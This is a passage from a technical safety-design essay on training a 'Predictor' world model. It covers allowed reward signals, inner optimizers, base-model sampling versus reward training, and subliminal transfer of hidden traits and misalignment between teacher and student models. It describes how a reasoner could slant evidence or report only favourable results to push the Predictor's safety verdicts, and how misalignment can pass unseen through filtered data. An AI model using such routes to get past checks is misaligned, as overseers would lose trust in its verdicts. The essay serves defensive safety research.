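An answer-key reward can also affect C_bad indirectly. Most serious harms have a posterior probability well below one half. If a learned bias towards certainty spreads to queries about these harms, it pushes all the estimates towards 0, so a single bias produces thousands of dangerous underestimates. The Scaffold would then let harmful answers through, even though no goal coordinates the errors. The argument from rarity is weakest against this kind of shared bias.

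Which of the two kinds a reward belongs to also depends on the grader. If the model can edit the tests that grade its code, or persuade a language model acting as judge, the reward depends on how its output affected the grader. Similarly, if the Predictor's own probabilities were steps in a long reasoning trace, a reward for the final answer would select them for their effect on later steps. The wording of Requirement 3.36 doesn't settle whether that effect counts as a consequence of deployment.

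In the paper's description of consequence-invariant training, the objective and updates depend only on the prior and the fixed dataset. A builder can therefore test a training signal by asking whether someone could compute it from the prior, the dataset and the Predictor's stated probabilities, without letting the Predictor's outputs affect anything. A signal should train the Predictor only if it passes this test and has its optimum at the posterior.

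| Signal that trains the Predictor | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss on raw text | Forbidden | The target is what people write, so it breaks 3.34, and the design permits only contextualized data |
| Next-token loss on contextualized records | Unclear | It scores "what did this source write?" properly, but alone it doesn't train beliefs about whether the source was right |
| Log score on fixed, contextualized data | Allowed | It is proper and ignores consequences, but the objective must also cover unrecorded statements |
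| 0/1 reward against a fixed answer key | Forbidden | It favours certainty over the posterior (3.34), with no plain breach of 3.36 |
| User approval | Forbidden | It rewards an answer for its effect on the user (3.36), and a pleasing answer need not match the posterior (3.34) |
| Task success, live or simulated | Forbidden | It rewards outputs for what they bring about (3.36), whatever the posterior is (3.34) |
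| Forecast error after deployment | Forbidden | The score is proper, but the forecasts may have helped to cause the outcomes (3.36) |

The two entries for next-token loss differ because the 2026 design can express ordinary text prediction as a question about a source. Given any opening words, it can estimate the probability of the statement that the source continued with a particular token. Training only on such questions could still produce a model that imitates human writers, including their goals. The paper also avoids starting the Predictor from a pretrained language model because of this concern.

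The ban on training on post-deployment forecast error applies to the training run that produced the forecasts. Later outcomes may be added to the dataset for a subsequent run as ordinary contextualized records.

### Goals that nobody rewarded

Even if a builder follows the table exactly, training might create an inner optimizer, a process inside the Predictor's network that searches for ways to reach its own goals. The online essay *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best predicts a body of data is likely to plan for outcomes, because planning is a more general ability than any collection of heuristics. One commenter objected that developers make predictors by fitting past observations and extrapolating, not by asking an existing agent to forecast. That answers the worry about using an existing agent, but it doesn't show that fitting past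 observations can never produce a planner.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the origin of the errors doesn't matter. An inner optimizer would still have to maintain a coordinated pattern of wrong safety verdicts, which they argue is rare and goes unrewarded. It would also have no memory of earlier queries, because the Predictor keeps no record of them. When the Predictor reasons through the Explainer's proposals, it must assign a probability to each step, so a misleading argument should show up either as visible scheming or as an inconsistency that J penalizes. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it can't put into words, and these would escape such checks.

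This reply is less convincing for C_bad than for R_shell. R_shell describes networks before training, when hardly any of them can plan. If planning helps prediction, training will produce planning because it lowers the loss, so the link between the two isn't a coincidence. The rarity estimate is also more persuasive if the network has to produce each wrong verdict separately, but a network with one compact goal could produce all 10,000 from the same few circuits. This doesn't show that such a goal would arise or be harmful, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

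### Checking the requirement and choosing the prior

Bengio and colleagues admit that Requirement 5.4 is hard to test or certify from a system's behaviour. To catch a violation, an evaluator has to find a shuffle that moves the relevant events and preserves everything else. Outside toy models, that means finding a deep symmetry of the world. Searching for dangerous Predictors can refute a claim that they are rare but cannot confirm it.

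They propose building the property in. The objective can be a weighted average of losses on individual queries, where each query has the same weight as its shuffled counterpart. An auditor would then inspect the code and the flow of data instead of the Predictor's answers.

This is a reasonable plan for the objective, but the update rule is harder. A network that reads text may learn faster about "heads" than about "tails" just because "heads" is more common in its data. Its updates would then be asymmetric even if the objective were symmetric. Bengio and colleagues call the requirement strong and say it may eventually need relaxing. An audit of code and data also requires complete training records, which a builder rarely has for a reasoner from another developer.

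The definition is relative to the prior P₀, since a shuffle must preserve it. In the random walk, the mirror argument works only because all published forecasts are equally likely under the prior. If the prior had instead assigned probability 1 to the Scaffold publishing one particular steering forecaster's numbers, that forecaster would have matched the posterior exactly and counted as invariant.

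The paper calls for a broad prior, such as one that gives more weight to simpler causal models, and argues that few simple models include the mechanisms needed for a coordinated harm. It adds that a posterior that gave significant probability to a hidden malicious agent would also predict that agent's harms, so the Scaffold would withhold more answers. The paper does not address deliberate tampering with the prior or the dataset.

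That defence works for a prior that someone has written down. A trained network has only an implicit prior, which comes from its architecture, its starting weights and the order in which it learned. If some of those weights came from a reward-trained model, the effective prior includes the effects of that reward training, and a test of invariance relative to that prior could fail to detect them.

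### Agency as a matter of degree

Critics on AI forums objected more broadly that the 2025 proposal separates agents from non-agents too sharply. Suppose a developer trains a model to classify chess moves by quality. Someone who plays whichever move it rates highest has a chess-playing agent, although the model hasn't changed. Similarly, a language model can be described as only predicting words. If almost any system can be described in harmless terms, such a description is poor evidence that the system is safe.

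A defender of the proposal replied that people fear powerful agents because training selects their outputs for what those outputs cause. This selection can be stronger or weaker. It is extremely strong for a system that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's share price. It is weaker for current language models trained on task rewards, which have shorter episodes and interact less closely with the world. There is very little of it for a system whose score depends only on its stated answer. People can still use that system's answers as plans, but training did not select the answers for what would happen when people followed them.

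Bengio also treats agency as a matter of degree, and measures it by how unlikely a system acting at random would be to succeed. In his example, about 1 move in 100 is good enough to win at Go, and a game takes about 100 such moves. Random play would then succeed with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰, which corresponds to about 664 bits.

This measure helps show how serious a breach of the rule is. If a builder keeps the best of fifty checkpoints, by any criterion, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most fifty times the highest chance that any single one is dangerous, which is less than 6 bits of selection. Ten rounds of retraining and choosing among fifty could multiply the chance by as much as 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. Gradient training on millions of graded episodes has no comparably small limit. One careless choice of checkpoint is therefore a much smaller breach than training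 on task success, although Requirement 3.36 forbids both.

The critics' point about degrees is stronger when applied to computation. Goal-directed training may need less computation to reach a given level of ability. If so, a builder who avoids it would need a larger training run to match a competitor, which would create more opportunity for planning to arise by accident. Nobody in the forum exchange could say whether this added risk would outweigh the benefit of avoiding goal-directed training. The theorem doesn't settle the question, because it gives no way to calculate how C_bad changes with the amount of training.

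## Deciding whether an outcome-trained reasoner is needed at all

A builder can keep every forbidden signal out of the Predictor's training and still want an outcome-trained reasoner somewhere in the system. Leaving the reasoner out is the safest choice. Hypotheses then come from an Explainer trained without outcome rewards, a base model, or ordinary search code, and an auditor has no reward-trained component to trace. The drawback is weaker proposals or more computation per query.

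Alternatively, the builder can keep the reasoner outside the world model. The Scaffold sends the reasoner a question, and the Predictor evaluates the answer. The system gains the reasoner's skill at finding proofs and programs, and no training signal passes from the reasoner to the Predictor, though the reasoner still influences the Predictor's inputs.

The remaining option is to use the reasoner's weights, answers or traces to help train the Predictor. This is the easiest way to get knowledge into the Predictor, but it also makes the safety argument hardest to defend. The appeal of each option depends on how much outcome training adds to a model.

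### What outcome training adds to a base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent, and reward training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 16 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only A.

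Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with reward-trained copies, mostly on mathematics but also on programming and visual reasoning. The trained copies scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a separate run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered pass@256. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

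Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would solve about 64 per cent of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning traces for the hardest problems that the models solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had at least one valid trace for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6. The programming results support the same conclusion, and a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

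They conclude that current reward training makes a model find its existing solutions more often, without adding new ones. The evidence supports this well for training runs of this size. Sampling 32 responses per training problem instead of 8 helped slightly. They leave open whether much more training would beat the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if training follows a curriculum (a planned progression of problems).

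How useful a high pass@k is depends on having a checker. If a base model proves a theorem once in 256 attempts, a proof checker can pick out the valid proof. But if only one of its 256 forecasts of a policy's effect on emissions is good, no one can tell which one when the forecasts are made. Reward training is much more useful when there is no checker, but that is also when its outputs are hardest to trust.

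Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, and its pass@k curve stayed well above its base model's. Imitating a stronger reasoner can thus help a small model solve problems that it did not learn to solve through reward training. But DeepSeek-R1 is also far larger, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its reward training from that of abilities it already had.

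### A few decisions with large effects

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 AIME problems to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a copy trained on correctness rewards. Reward training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. With 16 attempts, the trained model still led by 40 per cent to 30, so the base model does not always catch up quickly as attempts increase.

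Then they let the base model generate text, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4 per cent of tokens and brought accuracy to 18.4 per cent, achieving nine tenths of the gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, brought accuracy to 13.2 per cent.

These results support the view that the base model already has most of the skill. They also show that a reasoner can redirect another model by contributing very little text. The substituted tokens nearly doubled the average response length, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens, because the base model continued from each one. A builder who caps an outcome-trained reasoner's share of the text therefore doesn't limit its influence to nearly the same degree.

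### Reasoning without reward training

If the base model already has the skill, a better sampling method might bring it out. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) draw responses from a sharpened version of the base model. They sample each whole response x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability for x and α = 4. This favours responses that are already likely under the model.

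Nobody can compute that distribution directly, because it would require summing over every possible response. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm instead. It picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely the model finds each one. The procedure needs no answer key and leaves the weights alone. These are their accuracies for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

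| Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Sharpened sampling | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (science questions) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

The model's reward training was in mathematics, so it did not cover the programming test. Much of the improvement comes from low temperature, a standard setting that sharpens each next-token probability distribution separately. On MATH500, low temperature accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained.

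The method helped much less in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On the same mathematics benchmark, sharpened sampling beat sampling at a fairly low temperature by 2.4 to 3.5 points across three base models, but the reward-trained versions stayed about 10 points ahead. On the harder AIME problems, it gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12 to 22 per cent. Base-model sampling therefore looks like a reasonable substitute for reward training on moderately hard problems, but not yet on hard ones.

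The amount of computation required is another obstacle. Karan and Du's sampler generates about 9 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a 679-token response. The multiplier grows in proportion to length, so with the same settings a 6,500-token response would need about 85 times as many. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) attributes the inefficiency to computation used on passages where the model has few plausible continuations. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy from a different algorithm that runs 7 to 40 times faster.

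### Why sharpened samples are not probabilities

Sharpening avoids reward training, but it doesn't avoid overconfidence. Suppose a base model has the right probability for the compound from earlier, 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", and answers in one word. At α = 4, the sampler says "yes" with probability

0.6⁴ / (0.6⁴ + 0.4⁴) = 0.1296 / 0.1552 ≈ 0.84.

Sharpening raises the odds between two responses to the power α. At α = 4, a 3 per cent chance of harm becomes about one in a million, which would pass almost any safety threshold. A reward can produce the same distortion. If a developer rewarded a model with the log-probability that its starting version gave each response, and applied the Kullback–Leibler penalty described earlier with weight β, the optimal distribution would be proportional to p^(1 + 1/β), which is p⁴ when β = 1/3.

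With longer responses, sharpening can even change which answer is more probable. Suppose a model reaches "yes" through a single trace with probability 0.4, and "no" through two differently worded traces with probability 0.3 each. The sampler raises each trace's probability to the fourth power before adding up the traces for each answer, which favors "yes" because all of its probability is in one trace. The weights are 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 for "yes" and 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162 for "no", so the probability of "yes" rises from 0.4 to 0.61. This may partly explain a later finding, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that sharpening can lower the accuracy of majority votes.

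A builder can still use a sharpened base model to propose arguments, as long as the unsharpened Predictor assigns the probabilities. Estimating the probabilities by counting how many samples end in "yes" would bring back the overcommitment that leaving out the reasoner was meant to avoid.

A base model may also carry influence from reward-trained models. Zhang and colleagues cite work that links the "Alright" opening to Qwen3's training data, so the base model may have seen text in the style of reasoning models before it had any reward training.

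### The competitiveness objection

Some critics think that leaving out outcome training would severely limit the system. They argue that a capable researcher runs experiments, asks targeted questions and changes course based on the results. A system that can't act or explore would learn less, and developers willing to use outcome training would get ahead. Critics also point out that intervening is often the only reliable way to establish causation. When two quantities move together, either may cause the other, something else may cause both, or the correlation may come from selection bias.

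Bengio and colleagues reply that the component that acts can be separate from the one that holds beliefs. Audited Scaffold code or people can search databases, run simulations and call other tools. They allow a tool call only if it reduces the error on the current query, and the result may reach the Predictor only as conditioning information, the x in Q(y | x). New documents must go through contextualization first. For instance, if the Scaffold orders a second, independent assay of the compound and it is also positive, the probability rises from 0.6 to 0.82 with no change to the Predictor's weights.

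This answers the strongest version of the objection, since a Predictor can learn about causes from experiments that others chose and recorded, and the overall system can explore. That doesn't show that audited code would choose experiments as well as an agent trained by trial and error. Bengio and colleagues would allow a learned component to select tool calls if success is defined as improving the objective J. But J measures distance from a posterior that nobody can compute, so the builder would have to reward some proxy. Tools that change the world would also bring back the incentive to make events easier to predict, a problem that read-only tools largely avoid.

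The reply also depends on the Scaffold recording everything it tries. If a reasoner could order assays and pass on only the positive results, it could raise the probability to any level without creating a false record.

It is not known how much the separation reduces capability. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor could in principle recover everything an ordinary language model predicts, using the same data and computation, but they say they have not verified this empirically. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component planned at increasing scale. The evidence on reward training and sampling is experimental, but it comes from models of roughly 3 to 32 billion parameters and mostly from mathematics. It is weak evidence about the much larger training runs behind the leading reasoning systems, so a builder shouldn't assume that sampling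 from a base model can replace one of those systems.

### A decision procedure

The following order is a judgement based on this evidence. It starts with the options that expose the Predictor least.

1. **Find out why the query is hard.** If a fact is missing, as with the dog's unknown weight, more reasoning won't supply it. The Scaffold should look for the fact, or the Predictor should report its uncertainty. A reasoner helps when the available facts settle the question but the argument is hard to find, as with a difficult proof or a long program.
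2. **Try a base model with a checker.** If 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, about 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. At 1 in 1,000 it takes about 3,000. An outcome-trained reasoner is worth considering when that costs too much or the base model never succeeds.
3. **Keep the reasoner outside and check its output.** The check has to work even if the reasoner is trying to mislead. The table below lists the main cases.
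4. **Treat everything else as a claim.** The Scaffold can record "reasoner R stated X" and let the Predictor judge X. For safety verdicts, it should also ask the Predictor without the reasoner's input and withhold the answer if the two probabilities differ much.
5. **Consider training last.** Checked proofs and executed computations can enter the dataset as facts. Raw traces can't, and contextualized traces or small adapters on a fixed model need their own justification.

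| Output of the reasoner | Check that needs no trust in it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | An independent proof checker | The formal statement may not match the original question |
| Program | Isolated runs on tests that the reasoner can't see or edit | The program may fail, or do harm, on untested inputs |
| Calculation | Recomputation with separate code | The inputs or the formula may be wrong |
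| Counterexample | Direct substitution into the claim | It refutes the claim as written, which may be a misstatement |
| Forecast, literature summary or harm assessment | None that settles it at the time | The reasoner may have selected or slanted the evidence |

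## Choosing starting weights and teacher models

A builder can draw the Predictor's starting weights at random, copy them from a base model, or copy them from a checkpoint that has already had outcome-based training. Copying the checkpoint is the easiest way to get a capable network, but it brings in reward's influence from the start because reward has already shaped those parameters. LawZero's design also rules out copying a base model, though that may seem like a reasonable compromise.

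### Why the 2026 design avoids pretrained weights

Bengio and colleagues state that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, because it should be uncertain or abstain where the contextualized records don't settle what a factual statement means. Those records keep facts apart from claims. A pretrained model has read a huge amount of raw text that mixes the two, so it would presumably fill gaps in meaning with whatever people usually write.

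The safety theorem gives another reason, because it requires dangerous Predictors to be rare at initialization (a small R_shell). A builder who copies one checkpoint has only one initial Predictor, so the dangerous fraction in its band is either 0 or 1, and the builder can't use the theorem to determine which. Adding random noise to the weights would produce a range of Predictors, but they would all resemble the copied network, whose dispositions nobody has established.

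Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could start a Predictor from a pretrained language model and fine-tune it with the Predictor's objective on contextualized data, to gather evidence that their framework is safer and reasons more accurately than alternatives. A clean experiment would train two copies of the same base model, one with the Predictor's objective and one with ordinary fine-tuning. If the first copy did better, that would be evidence for the objective, but it wouldn't show that the base model's weights were harmless, because both copies inherited them.

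### What a "base" model may already contain

Models released as base models have often been trained on more than human-written text. Many developers now add a midtraining stage, a shorter run on selected data after the bulk of pretraining, before they release the base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes midtraining data that includes instruction examples and reasoning traces, some of them from the reasoning model QwQ. The developers compared mixes of 100 billion tokens with and without this material. The mix with it scored better on their benchmarks for base models, which gives other developers a reason to include it too. *Position* (2025), a paper about testing base models for reasoning, notes that instruction data often end up in pretraining, intentionally or not.

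*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and pretrains models entirely on synthetic data, including reasoning traces, with no separate second stage. It also gives a rough idea of what a developer loses by leaving the traces out. A 600-million-parameter model scored 24.3 per cent on open-ended questions when trained with the traces and 22.0 per cent when retrained on the same questions and answers without them. Factual recall hardly changed, but the score on a truthfulness test fell by 9.1 points. The questions and answers were still synthetic, so even the version without traces wasn't free of other models' influence.

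If the training data are public, a builder can start by checking the composition of every training stage, because a summary of the whole corpus can hide a small one. For example, the midtraining data listed for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct make up 34 billion of 4.6 trillion tokens, or less than 1 per cent. The age of the web text also matters, since recent pages may quote output from reasoning models. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that finds spans of a model's response that also occur in its training data and shows the documents containing them. A match doesn't show that the training text caused the response.

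If a base model's training data is closed, a builder can only check indirectly whether it includes output from reasoning models. One way is to sample many continuations from the base model and count habits typical of reasoning models, such as the "Alright" opening in Qwen3 mentioned earlier. A high count suggests that the model was trained on such output, but a low count is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a teacher's traits can pass to a student through text that shows no sign of them.

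### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect in a July 2025 preprint and called it subliminal learning. A later version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In the basic experiment, the experimenters use a system prompt to tell a teacher model that it loves owls. The teacher then continues lists of random-looking numbers, and the experimenters discard every reply that contains anything but numbers. They fine-tune a student from the same base model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often answers "owl".

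*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that Cloud's owl effect was 48 percentage points over the baseline. Traits also passed through code and through reasoning traces for math problems. In another version, the experimenters used a teacher they had fine-tuned to be broadly misaligned. Its students became misaligned too, even after the experimenters had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

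Gisler and colleagues then tested ordinary English. They had a GPT-4.1 nano teacher that favored one animal paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. Compared with a student of a neutral teacher, this student's preference for the teacher's favorite animal rose by 19 points for dolphins, 11 for eagles, and 2 or 3 for wolves and elephants. The result for owls was not statistically significant. When the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased insults about dolphins, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points.

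This seems to conflict with *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), which cites evidence that paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. But the paraphrasing experiments differ. Gisler and colleagues say the earlier one reworded the student's prompts, whereas in theirs the teacher wrote the paraphrases and so chose every word the student learned from. Shuffling isn't a dependable remedy either. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced each number in the lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. Between 40 and 92 per cent of the transfer survived in small Pythia models, and between 5 and 36 per cent in OLMo models.

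These results matter for contextualization because a builder will probably want a language model to do the rewriting. If that model had outcome training and shares its starting weights with the Predictor, even faithful rewrites could carry its traits into the dataset. Keeping each source's original wording in the record would leave fewer choices to the rewriting model.

### Why shared starting weights matter

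Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a single small training step. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ₀. The teacher takes a small step on its own loss L and arrives at θ₀ + εd, where d = −∇L(θ₀). For any set of inputs, its outputs change by about εMd, where the matrix M records how much each output responds to each weight. The student now takes a small gradient step to match the teacher's new outputs. Under squared error, this step is proportional to MᵀMd, and its overlap with the teacher's direction is

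d · MᵀMd = |Md|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's step. If the teacher's outputs changed at all on those inputs, the student moves partly along the teacher's step and, to first order, lowers the teacher's loss L. This holds even if the inputs are unrelated to L.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Suppose its harm verdict is h = a, its answer to a number puzzle is n = a + b, and both weights start at 0. Training on harm verdicts moves the teacher's a to 0.1, which also moves its n to 0.1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to copy only the teacher's n. Both weights affect n equally, so gradient descent raises each by 0.05. The student then matches the teacher on the puzzle, but its harm verdict has also moved to 0.05, half as far as the teacher's, although none of the student's training examples involved harm.

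In a student with a different starting point, the same puzzle answer might be n = b − a. To reach n = 0.1, gradient descent raises b by 0.05 and lowers a by 0.05, so the harm verdict moves the opposite way. In a real network, the current weights determine how each output responds to weight changes. Teacher and student share these connections if they share a starting point. Otherwise, there is no particular reason to expect the side effects of copying to resemble the teacher's trait.

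The theorem covers only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that a teacher far from the shared starting weights gives a clearer signal, but the student may learn to match it by moving in directions unrelated to the hidden behaviour. An outcome-trained reasoner may well have moved far from its base model.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps. They used a small image classifier with ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student started from the teacher's initial weights and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55 per cent of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10 per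 cent for guessing.

The student's updates were almost at right angles to those that would teach it digits, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean the same direction). When Kitkana and Arora removed this small overlap at every step, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, though the student still copied the extra outputs as well as before. A very small overlap that persisted through training was therefore enough to transfer the skill. A builder can't use the same method against an unknown trait, because removing the overlap requires a way to measure the trait.

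### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same between Qwen and OLMo models. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher chose cats 1.2 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent before training. Tests with dogs and tigers, and with Qwen as the teacher and OLMo as the student, also showed no clear transfer.

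Tang and colleagues ran many more combinations and did find some. For each pairing, they counted the runs in which the student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did. The last column gives the median increase across only those runs, in percentage points.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
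| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is usually much weaker without one. Exceptions included a 61-point increase between two Pythia models with different weights and data order. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the student worse at language, so transfer might be weaker in practical distillation.

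More data can strengthen the effect. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) gave a Qwen teacher a false identity, removed all identity names from its outputs, and trained a Gemma student on them. All five identities tested became the student's top-ranked answer. When the teacher identified as GPT, a student trained on 100,000 examples ranked GPT first. The paper concludes that a mismatch between teacher and student models may weaken transfer but is not a reliable safeguard.

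For a Predictor, distillation on probabilities is more worrying, since a builder would be tempted to use a strong reasoner's probabilities as targets. Tang and colleagues had student models write their own continuations of ordinary text and trained them to match the teacher's next-word probabilities. The researchers screened the text for references to the target animal. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30 the student acquired more of the preference from the teacher based on a different model than from one based on its own.

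Much of this transfer was easier to explain than the transfer in the number experiments. The teacher gave animal words slightly higher probabilities throughout, and the student copied those probabilities even though the words never appeared in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the comparison, in a variant that used only the teacher's top-ranked words, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million one, though some transfer remained between copies of the same model. A builder could exclude animal names, but nobody has a list of the words to exclude for an unknown disposition.

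A builder who wants a teacher from another lineage should also check that the lineage is different, because names and release notes are weak evidence. While planning their experiments, Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia variants, supposedly trained from different initial weights, had used the same initialization seed, so they had to retrain models themselves. Where developers have released initial checkpoints, the builder should compare them.

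### How fragile the effect is

Several experiments found no transfer even when the teacher and student started from the same weights. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that prompted preferences passed on in only one of four models, and that a more complex bias, "AI is superior to humans", did not pass on at all. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found no transfer in Llama 3.1. They also found that transfer depended on context. A Qwen student trained to prefer wolves named them in about 50 per cent of answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 13 per cent with an empty one, compared with 9 per cent for the untrained model. For a Predictor, this suggests that a source label might keep some of a teacher's influence tied to that source. But in some runs, the formatting markers of an ordinary chat were enough shared context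 to bring out the trait.

That paper's title refers to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The rank limits how many independent directions the change to the weights can take. Nief and colleagues saw the strongest transfer at middle ranks and none when they trained all the weights, so they considered the effect an artifact of LoRA.

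*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) attributes the peak at middle ranks to the use of one learning rate for every rank. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter chose cats 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 lists, students with all their weights trained also acquired the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues picked the learning rates that gave the most transfer, so a typical run would probably show less.

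For simple preferences, small updates and penalties that keep the student close to its starting weights also increased transfer. A cautious builder might well mistakenly use both to try to limit what the Predictor picks up from a teacher.

### Planted preferences and learned goals

None of these experiments shows that goals learned through reinforcement pass from one model to another in this way. Most of the teachers got their preference from a sentence in a prompt or from brief fine-tuning, and most of the tests asked for a favourite animal. A goal that developed over long training on tasks may have a different internal form. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the usual tests can't show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference for owls or only the concept of owls, because the student would say "owl" in either case.

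Builders should still treat the transfer of reward-learned goals through unrelated text as possible, though it is untested. The theorem makes no assumption about the loss used to train the teacher, so the same reasoning applies to a small step of reward training. Cloud's misaligned teachers passed on misalignment, a broader trait than a favourite animal. Feng and colleagues also cite *Beyond Owls*, a 2026 paper by Dubiński and others on the transfer of learned capabilities and backdoors. Goals can also transfer through the explicit arguments in a trace, and keeping only traces with correct answers can introduce bias, even if nothing transfers through unrelated text.

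### Correcting inherited weights

If a builder starts from a reward-trained checkpoint anyway, further training with the log score on contextualized records should move its probabilities towards the observed frequencies for the types of question the records cover. This should also reduce the overconfidence left by reward training. The further training does less for anything the records don't cover.

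In the two-weight network, the teacher's weights are a = 0.1 and b = 0, and the puzzle answer, n = a + b, should be 0. If training starts from these weights and corrects only the puzzle answer, gradient descent lowers each weight by 0.05, to a = 0.05 and b = −0.05. The puzzle answer is then correct, but half of the change to the harm verdict remains. More training on the puzzle would not remove it, because the puzzle error is already zero.

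A similar problem occurs in unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained language model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) report that a few steps of fine-tuning can bring a supposedly removed capability back, even in a model trained to imitate an ideal reference model that had never seen the unwanted information. Proper scoring also corrects a model through its outputs, so it may leave similar remnants. This is an extrapolation, because Lee and colleagues studied capabilities and did not test proper scoring.

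A builder can look for such remnants with a relearning test. The builder fine-tunes the corrected Predictor on a few examples of the old behaviour, does the same to a comparable network that never had it, and compares how quickly they learn it. If the corrected Predictor learns faster, some remnant probably survived. If the two learn equally fast, that is reassuring only about the behaviour tested.

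### Distilling into fresh weights

Lee and colleagues had more success when they trained a new student, a randomly initialized network, to imitate the model that had gone through unlearning. The student learned the desired behaviour without the unwanted capability. Such a student learns only from the teacher's outputs on the training inputs, so it has little opportunity to pick up what the teacher merely suppresses. They also propose UNDO, a compromise that seems to need less compute. It adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model's weights and distills the unlearned model into that copy.

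Starting a Predictor from fresh weights protects it only from teacher errors that don't show up in the teacher's outputs. If the teacher gives 0.95 where the posterior is 0.6, the student learns 0.95. Training a student to match a teacher's probabilities also breaks Requirement 3.34, whatever weights the student starts from, because the optimum is the teacher's probabilities instead of the posterior. A builder would have to correct the errors afterwards with proper-scored training on contextualized records, and could do so only where the records are informative.

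It is also unclear how long new weights resist subliminal transfer. When Tang and colleagues distilled strongly biased teachers' probabilities into Pythia students, those that had completed only 2,000 of their 143,000 pretraining steps acquired almost none of the teachers' preference. By 4,000 steps, students could acquire it. A new network may therefore resist at first, but it will probably lose this resistance as it learns language, which in full distillation it learns from the teacher.

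### An order of preference

The following ranking is a judgement. It runs from least to most exposure to reward and assumes that the builder then trains every candidate with the Predictor's own objective on contextualized records.

| Rank | Starting point | What it costs | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
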